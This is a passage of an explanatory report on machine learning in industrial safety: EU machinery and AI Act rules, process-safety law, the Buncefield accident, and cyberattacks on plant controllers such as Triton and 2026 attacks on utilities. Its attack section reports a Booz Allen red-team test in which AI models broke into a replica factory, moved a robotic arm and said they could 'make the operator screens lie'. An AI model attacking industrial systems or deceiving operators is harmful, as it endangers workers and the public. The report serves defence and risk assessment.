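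The law also has a weakness in how it treats retraining. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to arrange a new assessment. But a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it increases the risk, and it calls for new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Suppose a factory retrains a camera system on its own pictures, and the new version misses hands in dark gloves. The risk has increased, but if nobody concludes that the machine needs another protective device, the factory can argue that the change was not substantial. Process plants would catch the problem more reliably through management of change, which requires a review before any change that might affect safety.

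### Two laws for one component

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's first annex. Machinery law was the first entry in Section A of that annex, so a machine's safety component that used machine learning fell under both laws.

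The Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Several are similar but not identical to duties in the Machinery Regulation. For example, the Act requires manufacturers to keep logs for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires safety decision data to be available for a year.

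The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in that section, mainly the one that defines high-risk systems and one on testing in real conditions. The Commission must write the equivalent technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents.

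Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can follow the harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Authorities will then presume that the product meets the machinery requirements on high-risk AI.

### The dispute over the move

Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendment aims to remove overlapping requirements while ensuring an equivalent level of health and safety. Parts of industry had insisted on moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope, even when governments proposed a milder solution that would have limited the Act only where another law had similar requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational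 risks in Europe, says that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law.

The benefit may be smaller than it appears. The AI Act already let manufacturers include its requirements in the assessment they had to do under product law, and the amendment lists three provisions for avoiding duplicate work. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, asked for evidence that the old arrangement was a disproportionate burden. Manufacturers will probably still save some effort because they can work from one set of definitions and documents.

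Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argue against the move in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*. They object that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific rules until the delegated act arrives, and that nobody knows how complete those rules will be. They say standards can't fill the gap, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

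They are right about standards, but moving machinery out of Section A did not cause the delay. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties for all products in Annex I from August 2027 to August 2028, so machine makers would have had to wait even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move does add the risk that the delegated act could be late or weak. The duties start automatically on 2 August 2028 for products still in Section A, but they start for machines only if the Commission has adopted that act.

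Ståhl and Romani also go too far in saying that the Machinery Regulation currently contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since it has rules on learning control systems and makes a notified body compulsory. But their example shows a gap. A forklift's AI fails to recognise a person, the emergency brake does not engage, and neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why. If the system counts as self-evolving, the regulation requires a record of its decisions, but only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so the driver has no right to see it.

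The ETUC fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such a brake. The definition adopted in July includes it, because the brake's purpose is to prevent injury. A bigger threat to outside assessment is the uncertainty over whether a fixed network counts as self-evolving. Ordinary forklifts are in neither part of the annex, so if a fixed network does not count, the manufacturer can assess a built-in braking system without an outside body. The system would then probably not be high-risk either, because that status depends on an outside assessment, so the delegated act would not apply to it.

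AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* raises a different objection, that machinery law was not designed for the risks that arise when AI in machinery also sets the pace of work, allocates tasks or monitors workers. The delegated act is unlikely to help, since the Commission may use it only to add health and safety requirements.

### Water, gas and electricity

The move of machinery does not affect the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses. One entry covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act gives water pressure monitoring as an example. The duties for high-risk uses on this list now start on 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that whether they apply depends on the same definition of a safety component. That definition would include a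 neural network that detects a burst gas main and closes a valve, but not a program that only schedules pumps to save electricity, unless its failure could endanger people.

Notified bodies do not have to assess these systems, because only biometric systems on this list can require it. A camera that protects a press operator can therefore face a stricter check than software that protects a city's gas supply.

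A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a product model before December 2027 may also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

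### A press and a distillation column

Suppose a worker places metal sheets in a press by hand. Cameras monitor the space under the ram, and a neural network stops the press when it detects a hand. Such presses are in Part B if the ram can travel more than 6 mm and move faster than 30 mm per second. A conventional light curtain used in place of the cameras is also in Part B, as a device that detects people.

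If the camera system counts as self-evolving, it is in Part A. A supplier that sells it separately needs a notified body to certify it, but a press maker that installs the certified system does not need a second certificate for it. If the press maker develops the system itself, the notified body examines only that system.

If the fixed network does not count as self-evolving, the camera system belongs with the light curtain in Part B. The manufacturer could then assess it without a notified body, but only if harmonised standards covered every relevant requirement. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that there were no harmonised standards on AI under machinery law yet. For now, the system probably needs a notified body on either reading, unless the manufacturer can show that existing standards for camera-based devices are sufficient.

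Suppose a European chemical plant installs a learned controller like the one at Yokkaichi, again with separate equipment to protect the column. The column's pumps are machines, but the controller is not a safety component under machinery law because its purpose is not to reduce risk.

The AI Act is less clear. The amendment excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of tasks such as optimising performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Deciding whether extra demands on the column's trip would endanger anyone is much like deciding whether an AI component belongs at level C or D in TR 5469. Even if they would, the controller would be high-risk only if it were part of critical infrastructure or of a product that needs an outside assessment. A controller that a plant adds to its own column probably meets neither condition.

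If a neural network that tripped the feed to the pressure vessel needed an outside assessment, the AI Act's duties would apply to it directly from August 2028. European law treats devices that shut equipment down to prevent excess pressure as pressure equipment, and pressure equipment law is still in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

The most important law for the learned controller is the Seveso III directive of 2012, which covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances and does not mention AI. For liquefied flammable gases such as butadiene, its basic duties start at 50 tonnes and its stricter ones at 200. The operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, run a safety management system and have procedures for planning changes. Above the higher threshold, it must also give the authorities a safety report showing that it has done so. The operator must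 review its safety management system and any safety report, and update them where necessary, before making a change that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident.

| Rules | Camera system on the press | Learned controller on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Apply, probably with a notified body | Apply to the pumps, but not to the controller as a safety component |
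| New AI requirements for machinery, by August 2028 | Apply if the system is high-risk | Do not apply |
| AI Act duties for critical infrastructure, from December 2027 | Do not apply | Do not apply to a plant that makes butadiene |
| Seveso III | Apply only if the site holds enough dangerous substances | Apply above the thresholds |

Seveso III applies to the controller because it regulates the hazard, whatever technology controls it. Its weakness is that the operator is the first to judge whether a change is significant. As with the pressure vessel, extra demands on a trip can go unnoticed for years. An operator who assumes that the new controller is at least as good as the old one may never review the safety report.

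### The American process safety rule

The closest American equivalent to Seveso III, the 1992 process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), does not mention AI either. The rule covers processes with certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. Employers must document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as one such practice.

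The rule also requires management of change. The employer has to record the technical basis for each change and its effect on safety, and then train the people affected. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the original design specification. Substituting a learned controller for a PID loop clearly needs a review. A plant would have a weak claim to the exception for a retrained version of the same network, because no specification describes everything the first version did.

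American plants therefore face no new AI deadline, and their existing duties already apply to learned controllers. However, inspectors can hold a plant to accepted practice only where such practice exists, and the international guidance on learned controllers still leaves developers to work out many of the requirements.

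## Accidents in which protection layers failed

Safety calculations and safety laws both assume that a plant's protection layers rarely fail together. On 11 December 2005, two layers failed together at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, and petrol poured from a storage tank until the vapour exploded. The accident did not involve machine learning, but a plant with a learned controller relies on similar conventional layers to catch the controller's mistakes.

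### The night at Buncefield

The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident's causes, describes two safeguards on the six-million-litre Tank 912. An automatic gauge displayed the liquid level in the control room and sounded three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent switch, set above the highest of these levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

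| Time | At the tank | On the control room display |
|---|---|---|
| 18:50, Saturday | Petrol starts to flow in from a pipeline | A rising level |
| 03:05, Sunday | The gauge sticks while the tank keeps filling | A constant level, below all three alarms |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof | The same constant level |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately | The same constant level |

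The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, and the alarms depended on the stuck gauge. The only screen could show just one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. The supervisors had two and a half hours to act, compared with eight minutes in the pressure vessel example, but nothing prompted them to.

A level reading that stays constant while a tank is filling is a warning sign. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm for it, and an anomaly detector that looks for inconsistent readings might have detected it. But either would have needed data showing that petrol was flowing in. The supervisors had no flow reading for this pipeline, which staff elsewhere controlled. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour without their knowledge. Their screen also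 had a red emergency stop button that did nothing because nobody had connected it.

More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. The spark that ignited it probably came from the firewater pump, which started when someone pressed the fire alarm. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The neighbouring industrial estate was fairly quiet so early on a Sunday. The fire spread to more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds* puts the total cost at over £1 billion. Five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on*.

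### A test that could disable the switch

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, notes that the contractor's visit reports recorded stiff gears and some bearings that needed changing, but nobody changed them. The gauge was working each time the engineer left, so the problem seemed to be solved.

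The independent switch worked mechanically. The tank had a floating lid, and at the highest permitted level the lid would lift a weight hanging from the switch. The weight would raise a magnet, and the magnet would trigger the shutdown. A lever on the outside let technicians test the switch without filling the tank:

- Horizontal was the normal position, in which the switch worked.
- Raising the lever triggered the alarm circuit, as a full tank would.
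- Lowering the lever disabled the switch. This position was useful only in tanks where the switch had to detect a low level.

In July 2004, Motherwell's staff installed the switch without the padlock that was supposed to hold its lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear, and the staff apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering. After each test, the lever was left either in the lower position or free to fall into it, so a technician could see the alarm circuit respond correctly and then leave the switch unable to work.

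After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is a better safeguard than a padlock because nobody has to remember to replace it.

### How separate equipment failed together

The gauge and the switch depended on the same people and procedures, although they had separate sensors and an analyst looking at a drawing of the tank could reasonably have called them independent. Motherwell maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch. The depot had no effective way of tracking faults in either, and its operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

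Having two devices also made the faults in each seem less urgent. The gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, so each problem left the depot more dependent on the other device. Managers never examined the two problems together. In April 2004 depot staff already knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank for about three months before fitting a new one. A neighbouring petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months.

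The depot's safety report required a management of change review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out for the new switch. A review could have revealed what the padlock was for. Outside auditors who visited the depot checked whether it had safety procedures but not whether anyone followed them.

The outer layers failed partly because of the event they were meant to contain. Concrete walls around the tanks should have held spilled liquid, but the fire destroyed the sealant in their joints, and fuel and firefighting water leaked out. Fuel also drained into the firewater supply lagoon, which overflowed and flooded the fire pump house.

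### What happens to the calculation

Suppose an analyst had estimated the risk of overfilling such a tank before the accident. The gauge fails 0.1 times a year, the alarm and operator fail once in 10 demands, and the switch fails once in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

Chambers and Pearson (2011) write in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that an analyst cannot count a tank gauge's alarm as protection against an overflow caused by the gauge's own failure. Leaving out the alarm raises the estimated overflow frequency from once in 10,000 years to once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 per year.

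The other two figures were also far from reality at Buncefield. The gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year, which is 500 times the assumed rate. A switch with its lever down fails on every demand. Even if the supervisors had caught 49 of every 50 stuck readings, one a year would have got past both layers. Not every such failure would cause an overflow, because a gauge can also stick when the tank is far from full, but the estimate of once in 10,000 years poorly reflected how the depot was run.

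The PFD formula also needs correcting, because it assumes that each proof test leaves the device working. If a test leaves it disabled with probability q, the average becomes approximately

PFD ≈ λT / 2 + q

If one test in ten left the pressure vessel's trip disabled, its PFD would rise from 0.0044 to about 0.104, too high even for SIL 1. More frequent tests would reduce the original 0.0044 but not the 0.1 added by tests that leave the trip disabled.

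Poor management can connect two layers even when they share no equipment at all. Suppose nine depots in ten are well run, and each of their two layers fails once in 100 demands. In the tenth depot, each layer fails half the time. Averaged over all the depots, a single layer fails on 5.9% of demands. Multiplying 0.059 by itself suggests that both fail together once in 287 demands. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of depot separately:

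0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025

Both layers fail once in 40 demands, about seven times as often as multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest. Nearly all of these failures occur at the badly run depot. Repairing faults promptly there would help both layers, but buying a different brand of switch would not.

### The same mistakes after Buncefield

UKOPA (2008), the association of British pipeline operators, records that the official investigation recommended automatic overfill protection that was "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge. That is sound advice, but the switch on Tank 912 was already separate from the gauge, so better maintenance was needed as well.

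*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 risk calculations that fuel storage companies submitted after the accident. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often two layers seemed to share a level sensor or a PLC. One company counted gauge failure as a cause of overfill but claimed the gauge's alarm as protection. In 11 of the 15 cases, both layers ended with an operator responding to an alarm.

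The inputs also varied, with the estimated frequency of events that could start an overfill ranging from about 0.0002 to 12 a year. Some of that variation reflects real differences in the number of deliveries each site handled, but much of the data came from generic tables without justification. Only one study tested how its result would change if an assumption were wrong.

Human errors, like equipment failures, can be dependent on each other. Chambers and Pearson describe a site where one operator read the gauge and a second checked the level by dipping the tank. The company assumed that each operator made a mistake once in 1,000 times, and multiplied the two rates to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would be wrong. Britain's human factors specialists consider one in 1,000 very optimistic even for a single operator. Two colleagues at the same site also tend to make related mistakes,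 so a second check may add very little protection.

### Looking for machine learning in the record

Two public collections specialise in AI incidents. One, the AI Incident Database, relies on submitted reports and its editors' research. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026. Judging by their titles, none occurred in a factory, utility or process plant. Eighteen involved physical systems, mostly robotaxis and delivery robots. The database added 109 incidents in the previous three months. Atherton's May 2026 roundup puts seven of these in its physical category, which consists of vehicles, delivery robots, clinical devices and automated alerts. The two batches make up about a sixth of the database, so the rest may include an older case from a plant.

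The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor, which listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor collects news stories tagged with AI topics and uses language models to sort them. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. One entry concerns industrial control systems, but it describes a deliberate attack with AI-written code.

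Web searches on 6 December 2026 also found no plant accident involving a learned component. The search terms were "industrial plant machine learning process control chemical refinery incident" and "factory chemical plant AI control system accident explosion".

These sources contain no process accident traced to a learned controller, and no confirmed case of a learned component contributing to harm or a shutdown in a factory or utility. This finding does not cover the US Chemical Safety Board's investigations or the EU's eMARS database of major accidents.

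### Robots mistaken for AI

The cases that look most relevant mostly involve ordinary industrial robots. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it. The AI Incident Database includes a news report that the robot mistook him for a box. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that police rejected this explanation and said the robot only moved boxes onto pallets and did not use advanced AI. The box the man was carrying had probably triggered its sensors. According to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, early evidence pointed to human error more than to a fault in the machine.

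A robot at Tesla's Texas factory injured an engineer in 2021. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) calls the robot "likely AI-enabled or automated", which is a guess. It also reports that someone had mistakenly left the robot active during maintenance, which would be dangerous however the robot was controlled. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 620* describes the same injury but doesn't mention a learned component. The database also lists deaths involving robots at a Volkswagen plant in Germany and a car parts factory in Chakan, India, and those reports show no sign of machine learning either.

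The closest candidate is a 2025 test in China in which a humanoid robot, the Unitree H1, lost control. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the accident to poorly tuned balancing algorithms and reports that only cutting the power stopped the robot. The entry does not say whether the algorithms were trained, though such algorithms often are, and the robot was not running a plant. The OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), dated three days later, probably describes the same event, so the monitor's total may include duplicates.

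*AI accident* (2024), a post on a process safety blog, describes a chemical accident that seems to be fictional. In it, a learned system decides when a plant in Cleveland can safely open its exhaust vents, until a windstorm causes trouble. The post names no company, gives no date for the storm, and reads like a scenario written for training.

### Why there are no known cases

The simplest explanation is that few plants use learned controllers. Even the one at Yokkaichi has run for only about four years. Major accidents are so rare that a few installations would probably have none even if their controllers were poor.

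Suppose 100 plants each run a learned controller for two years on a vessel like the one in the earlier examples. At the usual demand rate, the expected number of ruptures is 0.0009. Even if the controllers were so bad that the trip was needed constantly, the trip and the relief valve would keep the rate below about 88 ruptures per million years, which gives less than a 2% chance of any rupture across all 100 plants. The lack of accidents is therefore almost no evidence of how good the controllers are.

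This protection lasts only as long as someone maintains the trip. A controller that causes one demand a month would rupture the vessel about once in 12,500 years if the trip works, but about once in eight years if it is disabled. A poor controller could therefore seem harmless for years and become dangerous after a maintenance mistake like the one at Buncefield.

Conventional protection layers may already have caught mistakes by learned controllers in real plants. This is plausible because safety functions regularly stopped the simulated acetone plant when language-model agents failed to correct a fault. Any evidence from real plants would be in their alarm and trip records, which companies rarely publish, and no public evidence shows how often this happens.

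Most learned systems also have little authority over the process. Many only advise operators, and the Yokkaichi controller moves two valves within fixed limits. This reduces the harm a system can do but makes its role in an accident harder to see. If an operator follows bad advice and closes the wrong valve, the accident report may record only an operator error.

Gaps in reporting are a weaker explanation for the lack of major accidents involving machine learning, because investigators study major accidents closely. The Buncefield investigation took more than four years and was detailed enough to identify a missing padlock, so it would very likely have found a neural network if one had been involved. Reporting gaps matter much more for smaller events. MIT, which classifies the AI Incident Database's reports by computer, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. According to MIT's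 timeline, about half of the reported incidents concern systems that generate images, video or voices. A brief plant shutdown doesn't attract the attention that those incidents do, and the OECD's monitor will not record it unless a news story about it mentions AI.

Official accident databases select cases by the release or explosion, so they should include an accident regardless of what controlled the plant, but they may not record how the controller worked. One volume of the US Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Reports* covers 25 accidental releases in 54 pages, which leaves little room to describe the design of the software. ARIA (2015), a study based on the French database of industrial accidents, used keywords to find accidents linked to automated systems and then analysed the summaries. A similar search for learned controllers would miss one that the report called only "the control system".

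A few extra questions on accident forms would close much of this gap. Investigators could record whether a learned component controlled equipment or advised an operator, which version was running, and what it did or recommended before the event. Plants could record the same information after every trip.

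## Attacks on industrial controllers, from Triton to 2026

The risk calculation for the pressure vessel assumes that failures coincide only by chance. An intruder in the plant's network can make them coincide by disabling the trip and then raising the pressure.

Suppose an intruder takes over both the control system and the safety PLC once in 1,000 years. Only the relief valve, which has no software to attack, still protects the vessel:

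0.001 per year × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

That alone equals the company's entire target of 10 in a million per year, and ordinary failures add another 4.4. To meet the target, the owner would have to keep such takeovers rarer than about one in 1,800 years. No plant can measure that rate, because attackers choose their targets and come back with better tools when they fail. If the intruder can reach the control system but not the trip, the same frequency adds only 0.044 in a million. The owner has little influence over how often people attack, but can decide what an intruder in the control system can reach.

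PFD figures don't account for attacks, so the current IEC 61511 requires a separate assessment of the safety system's security. In a comment for Kaspersky ICS CERT (2017), Evgeny Goncharov of Kaspersky Lab said that engineers often confuse safety and security and trust safety systems to protect them against cyberattacks.

### Triton

In 2017, the first known malware built to attack a safety system reached a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant used Triconex safety controllers from the French supplier Schneider Electric. Investigators named the malware Triton, Trisis or HatMan. According to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, the intruders gained remote access to the workstation engineers use to program the safety controllers, then tried to reprogram the controllers.

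A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares them. An error in the malware made the comparison fail, and the controllers shut down the process, as they would after any internal fault. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had not intended the shutdown. In 2022 US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute, alleging that the malware caused two emergency shutdowns.

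The comparison between the three processors is designed to catch random failures, since a broken processor disagrees with the other two. It gives little protection against malware that puts the same instructions into all three, so a more careful attacker might have left no sign.

A key switch on the front of the controller could have stopped the attack. The controller accepts new programs when the switch is in the "program" position, but not when it is in the "run" position. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the key was in the program position during the attack and that the safety system was connected to the operations network, against recommended practice. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, confirms that the malware needed both access to the safety network and a key in the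 program position. Like the missing padlock at Buncefield, the switch was a mechanical safeguard that worked only if people used it.

The key was one weakness, and ICS-CERT also listed two flaws in older versions of the controller's software, which investigators found while studying the malware. Control Global's earlier report had said that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the equipment.

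The only confirmed harm was the shutdowns. With control of the safety system alone, the intruders could have stopped production again, or disabled the trips, leaving the plant unprotected against the next ordinary upset. Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident* describes a worse possibility, in which attackers also reprogram the control system and push the plant into an unsafe state without staff noticing. On the pressure vessel, the screen could show 10 bar while the real pressure passed 14 and the trip did nothing. It is not known whether the intruders planned anything like this. Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports that the security firms that analysed the code found its purpose unclear and thought the code was unfinished.

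### The August 2026 advisory

Triton took a high level of skill, and because every safety system is different, its makers could not have used it on another plant without considerable extra work. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that AI was making such work easier. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) reports that attackers are using AI to write tools for breaking into these widely used controllers, and are disguising the tools as ordinary monitoring software. The attackers look for controllers that are reachable from the internet and run outdated software or have weak protection. Their main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

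The agencies do not name an attacker and report no physical damage. They say the attackers have read and written data on controllers, probably to study the plants and prepare for later disruption. The advisory lists damaged equipment and interference with emergency shutdown systems only as possible consequences.

The targeted models include Siemens' F-series safety controllers, which can run control and safety programs on the same hardware. This is the most integrated design that the 61508 Association describes. The safety program has its own protections, and the advisory gives no example of a safety program being altered. But an F-series controller that is open to the internet may give an intruder access to two protection layers. The owner may not know about the exposure, because a contractor may have set up the remote access.

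### Water supplies and a power plant

Attackers also disrupted working utilities in the summer of 2026. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports attacks on water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over six months, with flooding and loss of pressure. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) adds that officials in some towns told residents to boil water as a precaution. Officials can issue such notices without having found contamination, because dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks when the pressure in a water main drops.

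*ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) says the activity in the advisory is probably connected to these attacks, which Iranian state-backed hackers are suspected of carrying out. According to Sabin, the type of device in the advisory played a key role in the water attacks. AI-written tools may therefore have contributed, but neither report establishes that such a tool caused a particular loss of pressure.

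At about the time the water attacks began, hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. The Telegraph blamed a group backed by Iran and reported no effect on the country's wider electricity supply. The type of plant was still unknown in August, but in October Pogorelec described it as a gas-turbine plant. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was responsible for the British and American attacks.

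| Case | Confirmed effect | Role of AI | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Emergency shutdowns | None reported | What the intruders intended |
| Mexican government networks, reported in May 2026 | No evidence of access to control systems | Mapped the networks and picked out a possible route to water equipment | Whether the route would have worked |
| US water utilities, 2026 | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Possible | Who was responsible, and whether AI-written tools caused the effects |
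| British power plant, 2026 | Four-day shutdown | Not established | Which devices the attackers reached |
| Siemens PLCs in the US, 2026 | Data read and written, no physical effect reported | Wrote the attack tools | Who is responsible and what they are preparing |

The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say that attackers are targeting PLCs made by Siemens and other manufacturers.

### The Booz Allen test

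In October 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen published results from a Virginia laboratory where it had leading AI models attack a replica of a factory. The replica had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in the layered zones of a normal plant. Booz Allen gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment.

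According to Pogorelec, the models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that in one run a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the network's edge to the control network. A single run doesn't show how long an attack typically takes. The models paused for human approval before any physical action, as the test rules required.

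| Protection | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Firewalls, separate zones and security software on the computers | Slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way |
| A controller's refusal to stop on command | Held at first |
| A local setting against starting a motor remotely | Blocked the start in one run |
| Changed passwords | Missing on some devices, which still had the manufacturer's defaults |
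| Separation between the two production areas | Undermined by one gateway with open connections to 14 devices in both |

The gateway was part of the system that operators use to monitor and control the plant. A model that controlled the gateway could have sent commands to every PLC it had identified and, according to its own output, could also "make the operator screens lie". The pressure vessel would then lose its control system and the operator's response at the same time. An alarm with its own sensor would help only if its signal reached the operator without passing through that system.

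The test used default passwords, so its result is hard to apply to a well-run plant. Repeating the test with new passwords and a separate gateway for each production area would show how much the models depended on these two weaknesses. The reported results also don't show whether the models could have defeated a separate trip with its key in the run position. Booz Allen sells security assessments to industrial companies, as its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) offers similar evidence, reporting that Claude could help attackers plan attacks on PLCs that water utilities use.

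### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for industrial control systems. Schneider Electric's *Maximize the resiliance of your EcoStruxure Triconex Safety Systems* pairs it with IEC 61511, one for security and the other for safety. Under IEC 62443, the owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and defines the permitted connections between them, which the standard calls conduits. Safety equipment needs a zone that is physically or logically separate from ordinary control equipment. For the pressure vessel, the zones might look like this:

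| Zone | Equipment | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The trip's sensor, safety PLC and feed valve, and the workstation that programs the PLC | Sends its status to the control zone and receives nothing |
| Control | The ordinary PLC and the operator screens | Receives the trip's status and sends copies of readings to the business zone |
| Business | Office computers and planning software | Receives copies of readings and sends nothing back |

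A firewall can enforce these rules, but an intruder may find a way through its software. A unidirectional gateway is stronger because its hardware can transmit in only one direction. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend such gateways where they suit the connection to a plant's data archive, and CISA and its partners prefer the same one-way flow for AI systems that analyse plant data. However, one-way flow means that nobody can adjust the plant from the office or from a supplier's premises.

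The owner then sets a target security level for each zone. The four levels describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach by accident or without much effort |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial systems |
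| 4 | The same, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

Unlike a SIL, a security level does not correspond to a failure probability, so neither rating can be inferred from the other. A SIL 3 trip may have almost no protection against an intruder.

AI makes the levels harder to apply because levels 2 and 3 differ partly in the attacker's knowledge of industrial systems. In the Booz Allen test, the models supplied much of that knowledge. An owner who chose level 2 because local criminals knew nothing about PLCs should reconsider, even if the plant has not changed.

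### Keeping the safety program out of reach

The strongest protection for the vessel's trip is a safety PLC that nobody can reprogram remotely. A key switch prevents remote program changes if the controller enforces the switch's position. Engineers must then walk to the cabinet to change the program, but this is a small burden because the program should rarely change.

The usual reliability calculation understates the risk of leaving the key in the program position. If engineers leave it there for one week a year, or 2% of the time, a random event has only a 2% chance of falling in that week, but an intruder who is already in the network can wait for it. Before turning the key to that position, engineers should disconnect the safety network from everything else. Once they have finished, they should compare the program with an approved copy, because turning the key back doesn't remove code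 that an intruder has already loaded.

ICS-CERT and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in the program position. The Canadian agency also advises staff to remove the key and store it securely. These measures would have addressed the conditions that made Triton possible, though operators would soon ignore an alarm that sounds for weeks during maintenance.

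The August advisory's main recommendation for ordinary PLCs is to keep them off the internet. It also recommends that owners replace default passwords, install security updates, restrict programming to approved workstations and require a second proof of identity for remote access. Updates are harder to install in a plant than in an office, because many controllers can't be switched off whenever a new version appears.

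The advisory also recommends that owners look for controller changes that have no matching work order. This is easy in a plant with good management of change, but it doesn't work where staff change control loops informally, because they can't distinguish their own undocumented changes from an intruder's.

Many utilities have not taken even the basic steps. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require some of these steps at American water utilities, but Sabin reports that the agency withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

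### What stopped or limited the attacks

Real attacks provide limited evidence about how well defences work. In Triton, the clearest case, the controllers' internal comparison stopped the plant because the malware contained a mistake. The key switch would probably have been more reliable, since the malware could not install itself unless the switch was in the program position, but the attack did not test this defence because the switch was already in that position.

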